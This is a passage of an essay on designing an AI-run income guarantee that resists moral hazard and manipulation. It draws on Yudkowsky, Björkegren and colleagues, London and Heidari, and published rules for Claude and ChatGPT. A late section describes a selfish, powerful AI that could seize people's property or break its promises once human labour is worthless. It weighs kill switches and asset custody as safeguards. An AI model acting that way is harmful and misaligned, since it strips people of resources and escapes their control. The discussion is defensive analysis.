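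Pretending that no help will come is a poor remedy. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve before and during the 2008 crisis. A superintelligent AI might deceive people more successfully, but many people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence could improve the rules of the world and then stop intervening. People could treat those rules as they treat gravity. They don't pray to it, because they know it won't make exceptions for them, and they learn to use it instead. The rules would have to be simple enough for people to plan around. One reader of *Free to Optimize* objected that really useful rules might be so complicated that following them would feel like living under an alien mind. In Koster and colleagues' allocation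 game, their simple formula did about as well as the first trained AI and players liked it better, which offers some hope that useful rules can be simple.

### When the rule is cruel or wrong

A rule that let people starve to teach others prudence would apply without exception, just as gravity does to a child who falls off a roof. It would also kill people who had been prudent but unlucky.

The AI can usually offer something between full rescue and no help. Suppose it gives anyone who has lost everything a plain room, food and medical care. This costs $30,000 and leaves $20,000 of harm, so each case costs $50,000 in total. Few people would gamble if losing meant living like that. If 10 did, the AI would have 20 cases and a total cost of $1 million, compared with $3 million for full rescue and $2 million for a refusal that deters everyone. Basic help costs less in total than that refusal as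 long as it attracts fewer than 30 gamblers.

The designers could also make mistakes. Suppose they choose refusal because they think it will deter 48 of the 50 gamblers, but it deters only 20. Forty people then go without help, and the harm is $8 million. An updateless AI can correct such a mistake if its policy includes how to respond to new evidence, but the designers have to anticipate what evidence will matter. The policy could include a review every five years, based on statistics for the whole population. No single person could then soften the rule by staying poor, although a large, organised group might try.

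*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, mostly favours judgment over rules, since rigid rules can do harm in situations that nobody foresaw. But it says clear rules make the most sense where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgment may not be robust enough, or where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Large discretionary rescues fit that last description very well. Deciding whether someone is about to starve, however, needs judgment, and a person would gain little by manipulating that judgment if the help is basic.

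### Telling bad luck from carelessness

An AI that could tell bad luck from carelessness would not need such blunt rules. The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that a contract should use any information about what someone did. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites this result and adds that information people can easily fake should count for less.

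The driver's wiring illustrates Holmström's point. In the earlier example, a $50 check that halved the one-in-fifty chance of a fire was worth buying only if she had to pay for at least $5,000 of the damage. If an AI can judge who had their wiring checked, and bills only those it thinks did not, the government can charge less than $5,000 after a fire.

| How often the AI judges correctly | Smallest charge that makes the check worthwhile | Total paid by 100 careful households that have a fire anyway |
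|---|---|---|
| It doesn't judge, and everyone pays | $5,000 | $500,000 |
| 50% of the time | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| 90% of the time | About $2,940 | About $29,400 |
| Always | $2,500 | $0 |

A judgment no better than a coin toss is worthless, but an imperfect one still spares careful people most of the cost, although 10 of the 100 careful households get billed wrongly. In this case the government could avoid judging anyone by paying for the check itself, since the check costs less than the damage it prevents.

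Most carelessness is harder to define than a missed inspection. To work out whether the driver had neglected her health or wasted her savings, an AI would have to track what she ate, bought and did in the evenings. She would lose a lot of privacy for a rule that might never affect her. Whoever controlled the AI would also have a file on everyone whose income they paid.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson raised a deeper objection in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), an attack on the view that a just society compensates people only for bad luck. Anderson pointed out that this view would allow a hospital to abandon an uninsured driver who had caused a crash. It would also leave people poor if they had chosen to give up paid work to look after a relative. Officials would have to make intrusive, demeaning judgments about how responsibly people had lived. Anderson thought a society of equals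 should guarantee everyone what they need to take part as a citizen, though most people able to work would earn their share.

Better technology doesn't answer this objection, because a verdict that someone deserved to be poor would be even more humiliating if it came from an AI that never made mistakes. But the objection applies much less to a published charge for missing an inspection, which involves no judgment of a person's worth. The AI can use information about particular precautions without keeping a moral record of anyone's life.

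### People who learn the rule

Once people know what an AI looks for, they can change their behaviour to match. After an Indonesian census included a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula for aid eligibility, manipulation reached about 7% of the national health and social security budget. Björkegren and colleagues cite both cases.

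In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested a remedy for manipulation with 1,557 people in Kenya who agreed to install an app that recorded their phone use. They first paid participants to change particular habits, such as how many texts they sent, to learn how hard each habit was to fake. Then they offered up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, to people whose phone use made the app guess, for example, that they had a high income.

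Their model assumes that faking gets harder the further people move from their natural behaviour:

observed behaviour = natural behaviour + (reward per unit ÷ difficulty of faking).

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) estimate the difficulty of sending texts at about 0.035 and of making calls at about 0.48. A reward of one cent per text or call would therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 extra texts in a week but make about two extra calls.

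If everybody sent 29 extra texts, the app could subtract 29. But some people find faking easier than others, and participants who called themselves tech-savvy were better at it. An aid programme whose rule is easy to cheat therefore moves money from poor people to those who are skilled at faking poverty.

The researchers designed their "robust" rules to account for faking in advance and to rely less on habits that people could easily change. In some weeks, participants saw the whole formula in plain language, with sliders that showed what they would earn. Disclosure made ordinary rules 23% less accurate (give or take about 12 points) and robust rules 9.3% less accurate (give or take about 8). Designers usually keep the rule secret and retrain the system whenever people learn to beat it. In the researchers' simulations, retraining could converge on a poor rule or never converge, because each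 new version responds only to the last round of faking. A robust rule works better because its designers commit to a formula that takes people's responses into account, much as the relief fund does better by choosing a policy.

These results suggest that an AI can publish its rules without making them useless. But the participants were playing for a few dollars a week. People with a lifelong income at stake would try much harder to exploit the rules, and they might have AI assistants to help.

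Guessing people's needs from data can go wrong even when nobody cheats. Kenya's health authority uses machine learning to predict each household's income from answers to dozens of questions about how people live and what they own, then charges it a percentage of the predicted income. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) found that this shifted costs onto the poorest. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, compared methods of finding poor households in Bangladesh and Togo. A survey of household characteristics was more accurate than phone data, but phone data offered better value where the budget was small relative to the number of households. They estimate that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes. An allocator that gives everyone a flat grant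 needs such guesses only for extra help.

### What the AI should try to achieve

An allocator could aim to meet the needs that people report. This respects their own view of their lives, but people lose nothing by asking for more. If the driver says she needs $12,000 for a van, the AI has to believe her, investigate her or ration what it gives, and each choice brings back a problem already described.

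The AI could instead aim to maximise total welfare. It might then refuse her the van because it predicts piano lessons would make her happier. It would also give more to anyone who gained more from each dollar, including people who had spent their savings. London and Heidari (2023) object in *Beneficent Intelligence* that this aim puts every part of a life on a single scale, so that a large enough gain in comfort could make up for a loss of basic rights.

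London and Heidari start from the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which measures help by what people become able to do and be. In their model, what someone can do depends on their resources, their own characteristics and the society around them. A two-storey house is safe shelter for someone who can climb stairs but not for someone who no longer can, so people with equal resources can have very unequal lives. Under the model, everyone is entitled to a minimum in each area of life, and real help also has to advance the person's own plans. London and Heidari distinguish such help from paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation and domination.

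Some AI researchers use a simpler, mathematical version of this aim called empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions can change what happens next. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. By this measure, Yudkowsky's top-up AI gives people no power over their own wealth, because they end up with $1 million whatever they do. Under the AI that gives everyone $1 million, a person's total can still take as many values as their earnings can.

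Counting options is a crude way to judge a life because it ignores how much each option matters. Access to one good doctor is worth more than a choice of a hundred brands of soap. One person's options can also reduce another's, as when somebody buys the only road into a village. London and Heidari's richer model avoids some of these faults but is harder to put into practice. They say they don't currently intend it for automatic use and expect serious ethical and technical difficulties if anyone tries.

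Widening people's options also creates less moral hazard than the other two aims, though it still creates some. Someone who ignores an offer of training gets nothing more, because they have already had the option. But someone who gambles away a house has fewer options afterwards, and an AI that always restored those options would be rescuing them from the loss.

### What Claude's and ChatGPT's rules say about reliance

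AI companies already publish rules about how much their assistants should let people depend on them, though they wrote these rules mainly for conversations and office tasks. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider both users' immediate interests and their long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. Their constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get help that teaches them.

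In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, the corresponding document for ChatGPT, OpenAI described the assistant as a tool to empower users and aimed to maximise their autonomy as far as safety allows. OpenAI also treats emotional reliance on AI as a safety risk and trains ChatGPT to discourage exclusive attachment, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that added guidance on relationships with teenagers and on being clear about what the assistant can and can't do.

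The test of endorsement on reflection would be useful for a guarantee. The driver might well endorse relying on a monthly grant, as retired people rely on pensions, but probably not relying on an AI to do all her electrical exercises. But the test covers only her own interests. She could endorse an arrangement in which other people paid for all her gambling losses, so an allocator would need further rules to protect those people.

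### Who can change the rules

If the guarantee has to last for decades, people must be able to change the AI's rules, but a simple majority shouldn't be able to do so within a week. Suppose it could, and a wildfire destroyed thousands of uninsured houses that the AI refused to rebuild. Voters would probably order a rescue, and people who foresaw this wouldn't insure. If nobody could change the rules, the designers' mistakes would be permanent and the people living under them would have no say.

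It would help if the legislature could change the rules at any time, but a more generous rescue covered only losses that happened at least two years after the vote. Voters could then correct a rule they thought was wrong without rewarding people who had already taken risks expecting voters to rescue them. The legislature might still repeal the two-year delay after a bad enough fire, so a constitution or a second chamber would have to protect it. Basic food, shelter and medical care should not have to wait for a vote.

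The people who direct the AI may also be tempted to use it for their own ends. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses "moral hazard" in this different sense. It warns that overseers would face the same temptation as programmers and recommends that the AI act only if both groups agree. Both groups' agreement has to be necessary in practice, because if the overseers could build their own copy in a month, the programmers' veto would do little to stop them.

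Companies can currently revise the rules for their own models. Askell and colleagues expect Claude's constitution to change in important ways, although Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude's character. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* suggests that Anthropic should always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes, and say so publicly if it overrides either of them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI that only a few people control or benefit from. These attitudes are sensible for companies whose products change every few months, but a person deciding whether to save for old age needs a promise that the company can't revise on its own.

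### When the provider no longer needs anyone

The danger discussed so far is that the provider gives too much, but it might also stop giving. Trammell and Ho describe a common argument that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could organise and strike. If robots did all the work, that pressure would disappear.

They think this may be too pessimistic, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour isn't considered very valuable. That is evidence, but those people also have working relatives who vote, and most workers expect to grow old. A population in which almost nobody worked would have fewer such allies.

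Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain a very powerful AI that cared nothing for people. If people could flee to a rival, the AI would take less from them to keep them. If they couldn't flee, a patient AI would still leave them enough to keep producing. If the AI had no lasting interest in them, they could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless it paid them in advance.

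All three restraints depend on human output being worth something. Suppose an AI could either seize $100 worth of people's property now or take $20 worth of their output every year. At 5% interest, the yearly takings are worth $400 today, so the AI gains more by letting people keep their property and work. If human output lost 99% of its value, the yearly takings would be worth only $4 today, and the AI would gain more by seizing the property. The same reasoning applies to a selfish government or company.

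AI systems and their owners now need people to build data centres and supply electricity, much as the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker needs the motorist. Later they may have no selfish reason to pay what they promised. An updateless but selfish AI would pay only if people could tell beforehand whether it would. Suppose the payment were half of what it gained from people's help. Keeping the promise would then be its best policy only if people judged its intentions correctly more than two-thirds of the time. Thompson notes that designers can't yet reliably detect when and why even simple AI systems will pursue particular goals.

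People therefore need some protection that doesn't depend on the AI's character. Trammell and Ho consider giving citizens capital fitted with "kill switches", so that owners could shut down machines the way workers now withdraw their labour. They admit this sounds cartoonish and that destructive switches on vital infrastructure could be immensely dangerous. Milder measures include giving citizens legal ownership of the assets behind the grant, spreading those assets among several custodians and keeping the AI that makes the payments from controlling them. None of these would stop an AI or an army strong enough to ignore the law, so they should be set up while people's work is still valuable.

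### A draft specification

The following rules combine these ideas for an AI that administers a guarantee on behalf of a democratic government. They assume that the country can afford the grant and that the AI follows its instructions.

| Rule | Reason | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pay everyone a fixed share of national output, whatever they earn, save or seem likely to do. | Nobody gains by looking needy, and the grant keeps pace with growth. | It falls in a recession and is too small for people with unusual needs. |
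| 2. Decide by published policies, and never mislead people about what help will come or who pays for it. | People can plan, and a moving story doesn't bring extra money. | A bad policy does the same harm in every case, and people will study it for loopholes. |
| 3. Provide basic food, shelter and care to anyone who needs them, whatever the cause and whatever they own. | Refusal would kill people, and few would gamble for basic help. | Some people will rely on it, and it costs more than helping only the poor. |
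| 4. After other large losses, lend money for repairs and recover it from later grants, up to a yearly limit. | People keep a reason to take care without losing their whole income. | Unlucky people repay too, and losses beyond the limit fall on others. |
| 5. Reward specific precautions, collect only the data this requires and let people appeal to a human. | The AI can encourage care without judging how people live. | It will miss a lot of carelessness, and some people will fake the precautions. |
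| 6. Offer help that widens what people can do, and let them refuse it. | They stay able to manage without the AI and to supervise it. | Nobody has a good measure of useful options, and some people will refuse help they need. |
| 7. Accept a change in the rules only if two independent bodies agree, and apply a more generous rescue only to losses at least two years later. | Voters can correct mistakes without rewarding past gambles. | Reform is slow, and a determined majority may abolish the delay. |
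| 8. Keep the assets behind the grant in citizens' ownership and outside the AI's control, and let people replace the AI. | A provider that no longer needs people can't simply stop paying. | It fails if the AI or its operators can ignore the law. |

Under these rules, the woman who gambled away her house would get nursing care on the same terms as a neighbour who had kept hers, so gambling would bring her no extra help. If 2 people in 100 needed $50,000 of care a year, the care would cost $1,000 a year per person in the country.
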